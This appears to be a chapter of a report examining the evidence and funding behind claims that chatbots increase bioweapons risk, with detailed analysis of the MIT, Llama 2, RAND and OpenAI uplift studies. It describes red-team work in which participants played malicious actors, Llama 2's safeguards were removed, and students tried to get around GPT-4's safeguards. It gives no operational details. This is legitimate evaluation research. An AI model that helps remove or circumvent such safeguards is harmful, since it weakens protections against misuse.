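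### Biosecurity money before chatbots

Open Philanthropy was a major funder of biosecurity years before language models became a political issue, which makes the pretext charge look weaker. In February 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT's release, Inside Philanthropy's *Bill Gates Sees a Threat That Could Kill 30 Million People* reported a $16 million grant from Open Philanthropy to Johns Hopkins. It was the funder's largest grant for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness up to then, and among its largest for any purpose. Open Philanthropy explained that few people were working on biological risks that might become global catastrophes and that the field had little independent policy research.

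Biosecurity also had its own budget and leadership at Open Philanthropy. The foundation gave RAND $14 million for biosecurity, again to be spent at Matheny's discretion, on the recommendation of Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who led its pandemic work. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its AI governance grantmaking, had recommended the two 2023 gifts. A foundation that regarded biology as a talking point for its AI campaign would be unlikely to spend so much on pandemic research and training under a separate department. This is the best available evidence against the claim that the funders did not believe in biorisk, though it shows more about their concern with pandemics in general than about whether they believed chatbots would help cause one.

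The same history gives some support to a different charge, that funding had distorted the standards of evidence. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity scholar at King's College London, was worried about rich donors well before the debate over chatbots. *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos 2017) criticised Gates for using a security summit in Munich to draw attention to bioterrorism. Lentzos thought terrorists probably had neither the ability nor the wish to use powerful biological weapons, and feared that talk of bioterrorism would distract from state weapons programmes.

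In 2019 Lentzos examined Open Philanthropy's influence in *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?* Biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and reckless research as well as deliberate attacks, and Lentzos considered global catastrophes among the least likely of these dangers. Yet Open Philanthropy's money was drawing many of the field's experienced researchers towards them. She warned that such heavy investment "may irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking". She added that the funder had become powerful in international biosecurity policy faster than scholars could examine its effects.

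In response to her main point, effective altruists who discussed the article agreed that global biological catastrophes were unlikely in the near term, but gave them priority because of how many people they might kill and because the danger might grow. They also noted that every funder, including governments, influences the direction of research. Neither reply resolves her concern about concentrated funding. Even if Open Philanthropy ranked the risks correctly, a field that depends heavily on one funder has fewer people with an incentive to notice when that funder is wrong.

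By 2023 this mattered for AI policy, because an official who wanted a second opinion on chatbots and bioweapons might well have turned to Johns Hopkins or RAND, and Open Philanthropy had given millions of dollars to both. Two opinions that seemed independent could therefore share a funder and, through it, a view of which dangers deserved study. That year the blogger 1a3orn extended the complaint to particular papers, and David Sacks, who became Trump's adviser on AI, later made accusations against the wider network. Lentzos had not accused anyone of deceit. Her argument makes it plausible that the choice of questions and experts was biased, but one has to read the research to find out whether that bias made it bad.

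### What advocates chose to stress

The charge of strategic emphasis is better documented than the others, mostly by people who fear AI themselves. In October 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture published *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed halting AI development with safety researchers, investors and politicians, and had too often heard people say that a halt would be best but was infeasible, that asking for it would damage their credibility, and that they would therefore be tactical in what they said while avoiding outright lies. Leahy and Alfour replied that hiding one's beliefs in a way that predictably misleads people is lying, whatever the intention.

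Their criticism, which was not about biology, mainly targeted support for responsible scaling policies. Under these policies, a developer commits to particular safeguards, or to stopping, as its models reach set levels of dangerous capability. The critics thought many supporters privately wanted all progress towards artificial general intelligence to end.

A long comment beneath the post came from someone who, while evaluating a grant, had spoken to a number of people in or near AI policy who were either effective altruists or worried about existential risk. The commenter's central example of saying some true things while omitting others was the argument that advanced AI should be regulated because someone might use it to make biological weapons. The commenter said that people who made this argument were "in fact more concerned about the AI takeover risk" but focused on bioweapons because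 that danger was more defensible and easier to get others to take seriously. The commenter also believed that most of them did consider AI-developed bioweapons a real risk within 15 years.

This closely matches the definition of strategic emphasis, and it counts against the charge of disbelief, because the person reporting the tactic also reports that the belief was genuine. But the account is second-hand, and its writer named nobody, described themselves as far from the action and conceded that some of the people concerned would deny ranking takeover first. The comment also doesn't establish whether these advocates would have wanted the same rules because of biology alone, which is the but-for test.

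The writer explained why silence might spread even among people who preferred to speak. In a hypothetical example, young enthusiasts visit congressional staff, talk about AI taking over and propose a licensing scheme, but get basic facts about Congress wrong. The staff politely dismiss them. When an established group proposes a similar scheme six months later, the staff associate it with the amateurs. Policy professionals who had seen this happen, or feared it, were wary of newcomers, and the writer guessed that they pressed one another to keep their more extreme beliefs private. There were exceptions, including one person who wanted a new advocacy group not to try to match their own organisation's message.

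This writer thought omission became lying when someone gave a misleading answer to a direct question. Another commenter thought Matheny had done this in a Senate hearing. Senator Gary Peters had asked what risk artificial general intelligence posed and how soon it might matter. Matheny answered "I don't know", called the question difficult, and recommended measures that would make sense either way, including independent tests, audits, and tracking where large amounts of computing power went. The commenter said the answer did not match their best guess at his beliefs. This is weak evidence because it rests on a guess, and it is ordinary for a researcher to be uncertain about the timing of a technology that does not exist.

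Another reply was that advocates had been fairly open about catastrophe. Amodei had publicly given a probability of disaster, and in May 2023 the heads of the leading AI laboratories had signed a Center for AI Safety statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Semafor reported that the centre was an Open Philanthropy grantee. So the funder that critics suspected of using biology to hide its fear of extinction also supported the organisation that published the most famous public statement of that fear. Amodei had also raised the fear of extinction in his Senate testimony.

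Organisations that were open in public about their main concern may not have mentioned it in every private meeting. A legislator who had never heard of Open Philanthropy might have listened to a briefing on pandemics without learning that the speaker worried more about AI escaping human control. The existing evidence cannot show how often that happened. It does rule out a coordinated effort to hide the concern, because a legislator's staff could have discovered it for most of these organisations in an afternoon.

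Not everyone who called for moderate rules secretly wanted a halt. One critic of Leahy and Alfour gave rough estimates, warning that they were "not well considered". The critic put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 35 percent, falling to 25 percent if an executive order paused the training of larger models in 2024, and to 5 percent under a good regulatory agency with legal powers. Someone with those beliefs would sincerely prefer regulation to a simple pause. The critic compared such a person to a campaigner for partial nuclear disarmament, who is not lying by not mentioning that world peace would be better.

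Alfour was unpersuaded. In a follow-up, *On lies and liars*, he complained of readers who argued that lies of omission are not lies, including one who cited the courtroom oath to tell "the whole truth" as proof that ordinary honesty requires less. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later argued for candor on grounds of effectiveness as well as honesty. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he urged people in AI policy to say what they believed "loudly and often", because listeners take a danger less seriously when the speaker seems ashamed of it. He cited AI-enabled biorisk as one palatable concern that people raised in place of the one that motivated them. An insider was still making this complaint after the null results, which suggests that the practice continued.

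Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, again faulted policy organisations for caring too much about respectability when most legislators had never heard of extinction risk. He had devised a plan for the campaign group ControlAI to tell them directly. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that a team of three persuaded more than a hundred parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures in public. But it advises against opening with extinction when mobilising ordinary voters, who respond better to concerns closer to their own lives.

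ControlAI's success weakens the excuse that legislators would never have listened to the real concern. But it came after AI had advanced a good deal, and advocates in 2023 could not have counted on the same reception. The commenter who described their tactics had heard secondhand about an effective altruist in Washington who lost standing for admitting to fearing an AI takeover.

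## The 2023 dispute over studies without a control group

Lentzos had warned in general terms that concentrated funding could narrow biosecurity research. In November 2023 the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn checked the sources that one policy paper cited on AI and biological weapons, and called them propaganda. The dispute centred on two experiments by overlapping teams from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and SecureBio. Neither compared people using chatbots with people who had only the internet, so neither could measure uplift.

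### Two experiments

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023) describes an hour-long exercise in an MIT class. Three groups of three or four students asked GPT-4 and other chatbots to guide them towards causing a pandemic. The students had heard experts talk about biorisk, but none had graduate training in science or a technical background in biology. Each group shared one computer for the chatbots, and students could also use search engines on their own devices. The paper is based on what each group reported at the end.

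The groups came back with candidate viruses and an outline of how someone might obtain one. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". In the same paper they conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, and in the methods section they called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" without detailed records. The press reported few of these reservations. The Decoder's *AI chatbots allow amateurs to create pandemic viruses* described the hour-long exercise as a "field study" by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", apparently mistaking Cambridge, MIT's home town, for the English university.

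Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to test new models larger than GPT-3, developers to remove the most dangerous biology papers from training data, and suppliers to screen all orders of synthetic DNA. They did not ask for a ban on open-weight models. Their request for DNA screening suggests that biology was not just a pretext for restraining AI, since screening does not restrict AI.

The other experiment came out in late October. In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal and colleagues (2023) recruited 17 people with college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology. The participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one intact and one without its safeguards. They were told to play people with obviously malicious intentions, and they could search the web for papers the chatbots suggested. The researchers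 then compared the chat logs with a checklist, drawn up from public sources, of what an attacker would need to know. The intact model usually refused to help, but the altered one gave some participants nearly everything on the list.

This design shows fairly well that a model's refusals disappear once someone removes its safeguards, but it cannot show how much the model helped. Suppose participants found 80 percent of the items on the checklist. The model added five percentage points if similar people with only a search engine would have found 75 percent, and 60 points if they would have found 20 percent, but the published results would be the same in either case.

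Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that everything on the list was already public. They replied that models make complex subjects easier to understand and help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible, and that "ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior". They did not claim that models provide unattainable information. Their argument is plausible, but it is still a claim about uplift. If convenience matters that much, people with the model should get further in the same time than people without it, and a study with a control group would show the difference.

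In *Public Weights?* (2023), a personal blog post, SecureBio employee Jeff Kaufman wrote that his colleagues seemed undecided about their message. They had shown that publishing a model's weights lets others remove its safeguards. But if they had only wanted to know whether the modified model would answer dangerous questions, he argued, they could have asked it themselves. Recruiting participants suggested that they also wanted to know whether current models already helped people, and to test that, Kaufman wanted a comparison group with no language model. He guessed that this group would do quite a bit worse, though a prediction market put the chance of that at only 17 percent.

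### 1a3orn's check of one policy paper

1a3orn published *Propaganda or Science* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about extinction from AI. To judge the general state of the evidence, 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in Seger, Dreksler and colleagues' *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank. The paper argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too risky to release openly, at least at first. Biological weapons were among its main examples.

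1a3orn set two tests for evidence that open models add to the danger. The principle of substitution, a test of marginal risk, requires some reason to think that a model provides information people could not easily get elsewhere. The blocker principle requires evidence that missing information is what holds attackers back. The main obstacle to making an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. If information accounts for 0.1 percent of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a chatbot can remove at most that much. 1a3orn added that even if the evidence met both tests, a model might be worth releasing if it did enough good, such as by speeding up cures for cancer.

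Some of the citations were background with little bearing on the claim. Two described systems that used GPT-4 for chemistry, but human experts had built much of their own knowledge into them, in one case by writing 17 specialised tools. 1a3orn thought that anyone able to build such a system probably did not need the language model.

The most relevant evidence was Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts, on which Amodei had based his warning to the Senate. 1a3orn accepted the company's conclusions as "more than zero evidence". But Anthropic had published only those conclusions, so outsiders could not tell what it meant by calling the current effect "small". They also could not tell whether the experts, who had spent more than 150 hours testing its models, had spent as long looking for the same information online.

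That left two scientific papers. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) was an overview without experiments. 1a3orn found it reasonable but heavily hedged. Sandbrink left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching dangerous subjects, and called the risks "still largely speculative". The other paper was the MIT classroom exercise. Seger and colleagues cited it twice. Sandbrink, the Center for AI Safety and a biosecurity group also cited it, and Seger and colleagues cited the biosecurity group's statement too. A reader of all these documents might have assumed that several lines of research agreed, when many of the references led back to the same one-hour classroom exercise.

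This is 1a3orn's most valuable finding, and anyone can check it by following the references. Explaining it doesn't require a theory about motives, since citations often accumulate this way when busy authors trust one another's summaries.

1a3orn then criticized a paper by Gopal and colleagues that had appeared while the essay was in progress. 1a3orn argued that if the paper's conclusion was about future models, an experiment on a current one was irrelevant. 1a3orn also rewrote the paper's argument from convenience for an imaginary world in which web search arrived only in 2020, with Google in place of language models, to show how little the argument proved. Few readers would conclude from this version that search engines should be illegal. The parody shows that convenience alone cannot justify a ban, but not that convenience is harmless. Search engines may well have helped some attackers,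 and societies accept that because search is so useful.

1a3orn also complained that the paper had been revised to escape a criticism. Critics had pointed out that Gopal and colleagues gave the altered model extra training on published virology papers and then blamed the model for its virology knowledge. In a second version, dated 1 November, Gopal and colleagues wrote that the extra training did not appear to have changed the model's performance, but they reported no test comparing the model with and without it. They may have had informal grounds for the statement, but they should have given them.

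### Whether the funder bought the result

Open Philanthropy had funded most of the organisations in this chain of citations, and 1a3orn offered two explanations. In the first, the funder sincerely wanted to know whether open models were dangerous, the researchers left out the control group by oversight, and policy writers then overstated the results. In the second, Open Philanthropy "got what they paid for", which was research just good enough for a footnote in a paper by people who already wanted to ban open models. 1a3orn allowed that the truth might lie in between and made the ending more tentative after criticism, but the summary at the top still accused the funder of paying for research that would give the same result "no matter the state of the world".

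That accusation goes too far, because the experiments could have come out differently. If the chatbots had produced nonsense, or the altered Llama 2 had been useless to its questioners, the results would have been reassuring, since a model that cannot answer the questions cannot provide much uplift. The models could answer them, which is some evidence of danger. But the experiments could not show whether chatbots help attackers a great deal or merely repeat what a search engine would find. That was the disputed question, so the studies were a poor basis for policy.

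One of Gopal's co-authors, posting as a_g and speaking only for themselves, gave the most informative reply. a_g agreed that a search-engine control would have made the paper much more rigorous, and accepted that without one the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts. The team was considering adding a control group afterwards. Its participants might have read the paper by then, but a_g noted that this would not bias the comparison towards an alarming result, presumably because it would help the people without a model.

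a_g also disclosed that the team had discussed a control group before the experiment and decided against it "for various reasons", without listing them. For this paper, then, the omission was not an oversight. a_g explained as well why the team had run an experiment instead of simply reporting that experts thought a model could help novices. Policy audiences often did not see how a chatbot could assist a non-expert, and the exercise made the point clearer. A demonstration of this kind can be perfectly honest, like a locksmith opening a door in front of a customer, but the person giving it already expects to succeed. a_g's account therefore supports the charge that advocates applied loose standards of evidence. It counts against the charge that they did not believe in the risk, because a_g went on to defend it at length, arguing that models were useful mainly as cheap expert tutors.

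A second commenter had worked for 18 months at a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy and could recall only one project that the funder had initiated. The commenter guessed that nobody at Open Philanthropy had asked for research on open models and biology. Such freedom makes it less likely that the funder paid for a particular result, but it does not remove the bias Lentzos described, because a funder can shape a field just by choosing whom to support.

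Others pointed out that Open Philanthropy's money had also supported work sceptical of AI biorisk, citing a 2023 paper by Montague. *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* argued that a poorly resourced attacker could not produce a biological agent capable of very large-scale harm. It criticised policies that restrict access to biotechnology for large numbers of people and recommended intelligence work to look for the few well-funded programmes that could succeed. Montague held posts at Johns Hopkins and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, both of which had received Open Philanthropy grants.

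1a3orn's essay describes what appears to be Montague's paper, although the commenter who raised the paper thought 1a3orn had overlooked it. 1a3orn complains that people worried about AI had ignored it, and could find no mention of it on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum or even the institute's own website. The funder supported researchers who reached an unwelcome conclusion, and the people who write policy papers did not cite them. This pattern suggests that the community notices findings that support its views, more than it suggests that the funder pays for such findings. A commenter who mentioned the institute's funding reached a similar view, blaming what looked "juicy" to the AI safety community more than the funders.

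### What the policy paper had claimed

1a3orn had described Seger and colleagues as arguing for a ban on powerful open models. A commenter, elifland, replied that the paper did not recommend banning any current model, and quoted a footnote: "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". In the same footnote, the authors declined to predict how risky the next generation would be, saying only that developers should assess the risks and be willing to withhold a model if the risks outweighed the benefits.

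1a3orn conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but thought Seger and colleagues were switching between two positions. Taken literally, the footnote made their position almost a tautology, since nobody favours releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits. Elsewhere, though, they had written that it was "prudent to assume" that the next generation of models could be capable enough to pose specific extreme risks, and they wanted developers and policymakers to act immediately.

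The two statements are compatible, because one can prepare for a danger without predicting it. Still, a legislator who read the main text and skipped the footnotes would have come away more alarmed than the evidence justified. The citation of the classroom exercise had a similar effect. Seger and colleagues cited it where they wrote that models too dangerous to release might include any that could "materially assist" the development of biological weapons. The sentence doesn't place any existing model in that category, but the citation makes the category look less hypothetical.

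Seger and colleagues also discussed ulterior motives more openly than one would expect of propagandists. They warned that companies might use safety concerns "as an excuse to gain a competitive advantage" and said that people should take this possibility seriously. One of their co-authors agreed in the thread with 1a3orn's criticisms of the biorisk literature and of how strongly the paper had put its case, but objected to how 1a3orn had justified choosing the paper. 1a3orn had said that many AI policy specialists praised it, but the four people linked as examples had all helped write it, and their posts mostly congratulated the lead author.

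Gopal and colleagues had also proposed that developers who release a model's weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for any resulting catastrophe and required to insure against it. A commenter noted that this was not a ban. 1a3orn replied that it would amount to one, and that a similar rule for open-source software in 1995 would have stopped almost all of it from being released. Under the proposal, though, a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing to insure. Whether the rule worked as a ban would depend on how insurers priced a risk that nobody had yet measured, so the missing control group mattered here too.

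Late in the discussion, someone said that nobody had disputed the essay's central thesis, which they summarised as a network of Open Philanthropy-funded advocates citing one another "in service of the party line". An earlier critic of the essay then disputed it, saying they saw no party line and did not think the policy paper had vastly misrepresented the evidence. The critic did find "more advocacy than science" reasonably accurate, if a little exaggerated, and said the people who tested models for biological risk often seemed biased. The critic suggested that these testers had perhaps concluded for other reasons that the risk was important and were promoting tests that showed little either way.

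Another participant blamed deference, saying that people who worked on controlling AI considered biology outside their expertise and took headline results at face value. The participant admitted doing the same. This deference was harder to correct because biosecurity researchers kept some of their evidence secret.

### Evidence that researchers keep secret

Gopal and colleagues withheld their detailed chat logs as an "information hazard", biosecurity researchers' term for true information that could help someone cause harm. They published only selected responses. Readers with "legitimate interests" could ask the corresponding author for more, and the authors would decide case by case.

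Withholding dangerous details is easy to defend. A paper proving that a chatbot could guide a novice through every step of an attack would be most convincing if it printed the steps, but it would then also serve as a manual for the attack. However, a group with no evidence can claim that its details are too dangerous to publish just as easily as a group with frightening evidence can, so outsiders learn almost nothing from the claim about whether the evidence exists. The public record may therefore understate the danger, if researchers withhold their most alarming findings, or secrecy may be hiding a weak case.

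A SecureBio employee in the thread praised the essay and agreed that none of the papers showed that current models increased the risk, but then raised the problem. The employee thought the field made sense only if one assumed that its members had formed their views partly from evidence they could not share. Secrecy could mislead the researchers too. Someone who misinterprets a dangerous example and tells nobody about it "is still wrong" but has no critic to point out the mistake.

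1a3orn agreed with most of this and concluded that an organisation that wants new laws on the basis of secret information must be "absolutely above reproach" in its reasoning, evidence, funding and freedom from bias, because it is asking a democratic society for extraordinary trust. The reasoning it does publish should be easy to follow, open to refutation and modest in its claims. It should also pay trusted people who disagree with it to join the research. 1a3orn also wanted researchers, before proposing any policy, to explain how they thought language models contributed to the total biological risk and what evidence would show that they did not. Both of the disputed papers had gone straight from an experiment to recommendations.

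The employee doubted that laws based on secrets were so extraordinary, since legislators rely on what intelligence agencies know when they write laws about nuclear secrets or spying. A third person answered with Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, secret information that appeared when a government needed it. The comparison with intelligence agencies is also weak because selected legislators or judges in many democracies can inspect classified evidence, whereas in 2023 a private research group could choose who saw its chat logs. 1a3orn's proposal to pay sceptics to take part would provide some of the missing oversight. A sceptic who had signed a confidentiality agreement could report whether the hidden evidence was persuasive without revealing it, and one more careful reader would add little risk.

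The employee and 1a3orn disagreed less than this exchange suggests. The employee's case for making developers liable had four steps. The employee said that only one depended on hazardous information, namely that models without safeguards would soon pass 1a3orn's two tests if they did not already. The other steps were that safeguards might work, that people could easily remove them from public models, and that liability would give developers a reason to estimate the danger before release. The employee also thought researchers could safely study how well models met the two tests, using more thorough experiments than the one by Gopal and colleagues.

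Publicly showing that missing information is what stops attackers could be dangerous, because researchers might have to say which information is missing. Substitution is much safer to test. Researchers can run an uplift study, keep the task and the answers private, and publish only the two groups' average scores, which tell an attacker almost nothing. Researchers have since published comparisons of this kind, including *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks*. The need for secrecy therefore explains why Gopal and colleagues withheld their chat logs, but not why they had no control group.

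RAND was already running an experiment with an internet-only group but had not yet reported any results. When a commenter asked about the design, 1a3orn doubted it because RAND had barred participants from using printed material. Language models had almost certainly learned from textbooks, so only the teams with a model would have a substitute for them, which would tend to exaggerate the uplift. 1a3orn also mentioned Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND and Matheny's seat on Anthropic's trust, and left readers to decide how much they mattered.

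## The RAND and OpenAI experiments of January 2024

RAND was already running its comparison while 1a3orn and others argued about missing control groups. The RAND researchers Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the results on 25 January 2024 in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, reporting no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with and without a language model. Six days later, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* reported small gains that were also not statistically significant. Both experiments tested models from 2023, which developers have since replaced.

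### RAND's twelve teams

RAND recruited 45 researchers, 27 from its own staff and 18 from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. The main experiment used 36 of them, in 12 teams of three. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios and wrote a plan for a biological attack. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a model called LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and never identified the models.

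Each team had seven calendar weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member, or 240 hours for a single plan, compared with one hour in the MIT classroom exercise and one to three hours in the Llama 2 experiment. The teams could not use printed material, a rule that 1a3orn had expected to exaggerate the models' value. RAND still obtained a null result, which the rule would have made less likely if 1a3orn was right.

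Eight experts scored the plans on a nine-point scale, from 1 for catastrophic flaws to 9 for a flawless plan. RAND called scores of 1 to 3 untenable, 4 to 6 problematic and 7 to 9 satisfactory. Four of the experts judged whether the biology would work, and the other four, all security specialists, judged the operation. The experts scored the plans separately, met for two days to hear the harshest and most generous scorers explain their scores, and then scored again.

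RAND measured a plan's overall viability by taking the square root of the product of its biology and operations scores. A plan that scored 3 for both got a 3, while a plan that scored 5 for one and 1 for the other got only 2.2, although its ordinary average is also 3. This method suits attack plans, since an attack fails if either half of the plan fails.

| Teams | Average viability | Difference from internet only | p-value |
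|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Both models together (8 teams) | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of RAND's p-values came close to that threshold. The teams with a model did slightly worse on average than the teams without one. No team in either group wrote a satisfactory plan.

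The chat logs and interviews suggest why the models helped so little. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users went back to search engines. One team said that LLM A "just saves time". LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, which slowed them down. One LLM B team said it had been getting the information it needed, then produced the lowest-scoring plan of the twelve. People can evidently find a chatbot helpful without doing better work, which is another reason to distrust exercises like the one at MIT, which relied on students' own reports.

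RAND also ran three teams with different backgrounds, outside the main comparison. These teams produced both the highest and the lowest scores in the study. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was in a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model.

### From the interim report to the final one

RAND had published an interim report on 16 October 2023, and some readers took the final report as a reversal. DailyAI's *OpenAI says GPT-4 could help you make a bioweapon, maybe* (2024) described RAND as first saying that AI "might" help build a bioweapon and then that it "probably couldn't".

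The two reports describe the same experiment at different stages. The interim report explained the design and gave examples of worrying text the models had produced, but it did not compare the plans. According to its abstract, which Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat* reproduces, the operational impact of such text was "a subject for future research". The day after the interim report came out, RAND wrote in a newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), that it remained to be seen whether existing models posed a new level of threat beyond the harmful information already online.

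The final report also included several worrying outputs. Mouton and colleagues called these "unfortunate" and reserved "harmful" for outputs that could substantially increase the danger an attacker posed. The interim report had left open whether any outputs were harmful in this sense. In the final report, they found that none were, because the unfortunate outputs generally repeated what was already on the internet.

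RAND nevertheless made the misreading easy. It released the alarming examples two weeks before Biden signed his executive order, but did not publish the comparison showing how little such output had helped until three months after the examples. Its publicity then overstated the reassuring result. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), the newsletter announcing the final report, stated that existing models were "not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". In the report itself, Mouton and colleagues also said that planning an attack was beyond the models of summer 2023, but they added that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They had not measured how far short the models fell, so they could not say whether the next ones would manage it. DailyAI quoted Mouton repeating the warning about future models.

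### What twelve plans can rule out

With so few teams, luck strongly affects the averages. The eight plans written with a model scored from 1.98 to 5.11, so moving one strong team from one group to the other could have changed the sign of the result. The published scores allow a rough estimate of how large an effect RAND could have missed.

The first step is the standard error, which is the typical amount by which the measured difference would stray from the true one if RAND repeated the experiment with new teams. It depends on the variance of the scores, a measure of how widely they spread, and on the number of plans. The variance was 0.34 among the four internet-only plans and 0.99 among the eight others:

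√(0.34 / 4 + 0.99 / 8) ≈ 0.457 points

RAND measured a difference of −0.22 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −1.25 to +0.80. For samples of this size, the interval extends about 2.24 standard errors, or 1.03 points, on either side of the measured difference. Intervals calculated this way contain the true difference in 95 out of 100 repeated experiments.

The data are therefore compatible with the models having made plans more than a point worse or 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would have raised the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3, near the bottom of the "problematic" range and 2.7 points short of "satisfactory". RAND's result is strong evidence that the models tested did not turn teams like these into competent planners of biological attacks, but weak evidence on whether the models helped modestly.

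The same standard error gives an estimate of the RAND study's power. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0. That is right in the sense that a measured difference of about that size would just have reached significance. But if the models had truly added one point, the measured difference would have had only about a 50 percent chance of being that large. For an 80 percent chance of finding a significant difference, which researchers commonly aim for, the true gain would have had to be about 1.4 points.

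They also wrote that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times as large. The same arithmetic gives a sample about sixteen times as large, because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size.

These estimates assume that the twelve scores are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, and they do not account for some scenarios being harder than others. Comparing teams only with others in the same scenario corrects for difficulty, but it leaves just four differences to analyse and widens the interval to about −1.4 to +1.0.

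Defenders of the biorisk warnings often argue that the same differences might have been statistically significant in a larger study. Walsh (2024) made this point about both experiments in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The argument works for OpenAI's experiment, but in RAND's, the same difference in a larger sample would have shown that the models made plans slightly worse. A larger RAND study could still have found a benefit, but only if its estimate differed. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the early evidence, obscures the direction of RAND's result by stating that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase in risk.

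Failing to find a difference is not enough to show that a model is safe. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand the largest effect they would consider harmless, then check whether the data rule out anything larger. RAND's data would have passed such a test with a limit of one point, but failed with a limit of half a point. RAND set no limit, and nobody knew how many points on its scale would make a real attack more likely.

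The same paper recommends enough participants for a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, asks developers to state what their experiments have the power to show. But small trials have continued. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one from 2025 with eight participants. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-person trial comparing a new model, Beam, with a rival, Kimi K3. One person earned about 85 percent of the Kimi group's total score. The developers acknowledged that the results were not statistically significant but concluded that neither model materially helped novices. Comparing two models cannot establish that by itself, even with many more participants.

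### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI tested people working alone. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly gave half of each cohort only the internet and the other half the internet and GPT-4, making four groups of 25.

The participants worked under supervision and had up to five hours to complete five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Most finished in about three hours. Specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking scheme, and the graders did not know which answers came from participants with access to a model. OpenAI told the internet-only participants that it would disqualify them for using any generative AI, including the AI features of search engines. That rule became harder to enforce after 2023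 because, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* points out, AI spread through search engines and online text.

Graders scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy (whether it included the key steps) and for completeness (whether it included the necessary details). Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. The model did not make answers more innovative, save time or make the tasks feel easier. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might partly reflect the fact that models write long answers, while people do not always record every detail they find.

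None of the differences was statistically significant by OpenAI's test. OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift", but also thought that GPT-4 "may increase experts' ability to access information about biological threats". Newsletters interpreted the result differently. *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described the additional risk as negligible, whereas DailyAI saw some reason for caution. People who did not dismiss the danger also overread the result, as when someone on LessWrong shared the study under the title *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*.

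The experts' larger gain is hard to interpret because they used a different model from the students. OpenAI gave the experts a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, and gave the students the standard version with its safeguards. By one count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. OpenAI also noticed students spending a fair amount of time trying to get around the safeguards. The experts' gain of 0.88 may have exceeded the students' 0.25 because experts make better use of a chatbot, because the safeguards worked, or because small samples are noisy. To separate the first two explanations, OpenAI would have had to give some students the research version, which it withheld from them for safety reasons.

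### Why the number of tests decided the result

In a footnote, OpenAI disclosed that the difference in accuracy would have been statistically significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The verdict depended on how many questions the experiment was supposed to answer:

1. If a model has no effect, a single test at the usual threshold of 0.05 has a 5 percent chance of finding a significant difference anyway.
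2. OpenAI ran tests for five measures, on five tasks, in two cohorts. Counting every combination gives 50 tests, though OpenAI did not state the number it used.
3. If the model had no effect on anything, 50 independent tests would produce two or three false alarms on average, and the chance of at least one would be 92 percent.
4. The Bonferroni correction prevents this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests. For 50 tests, the new threshold is 0.001.
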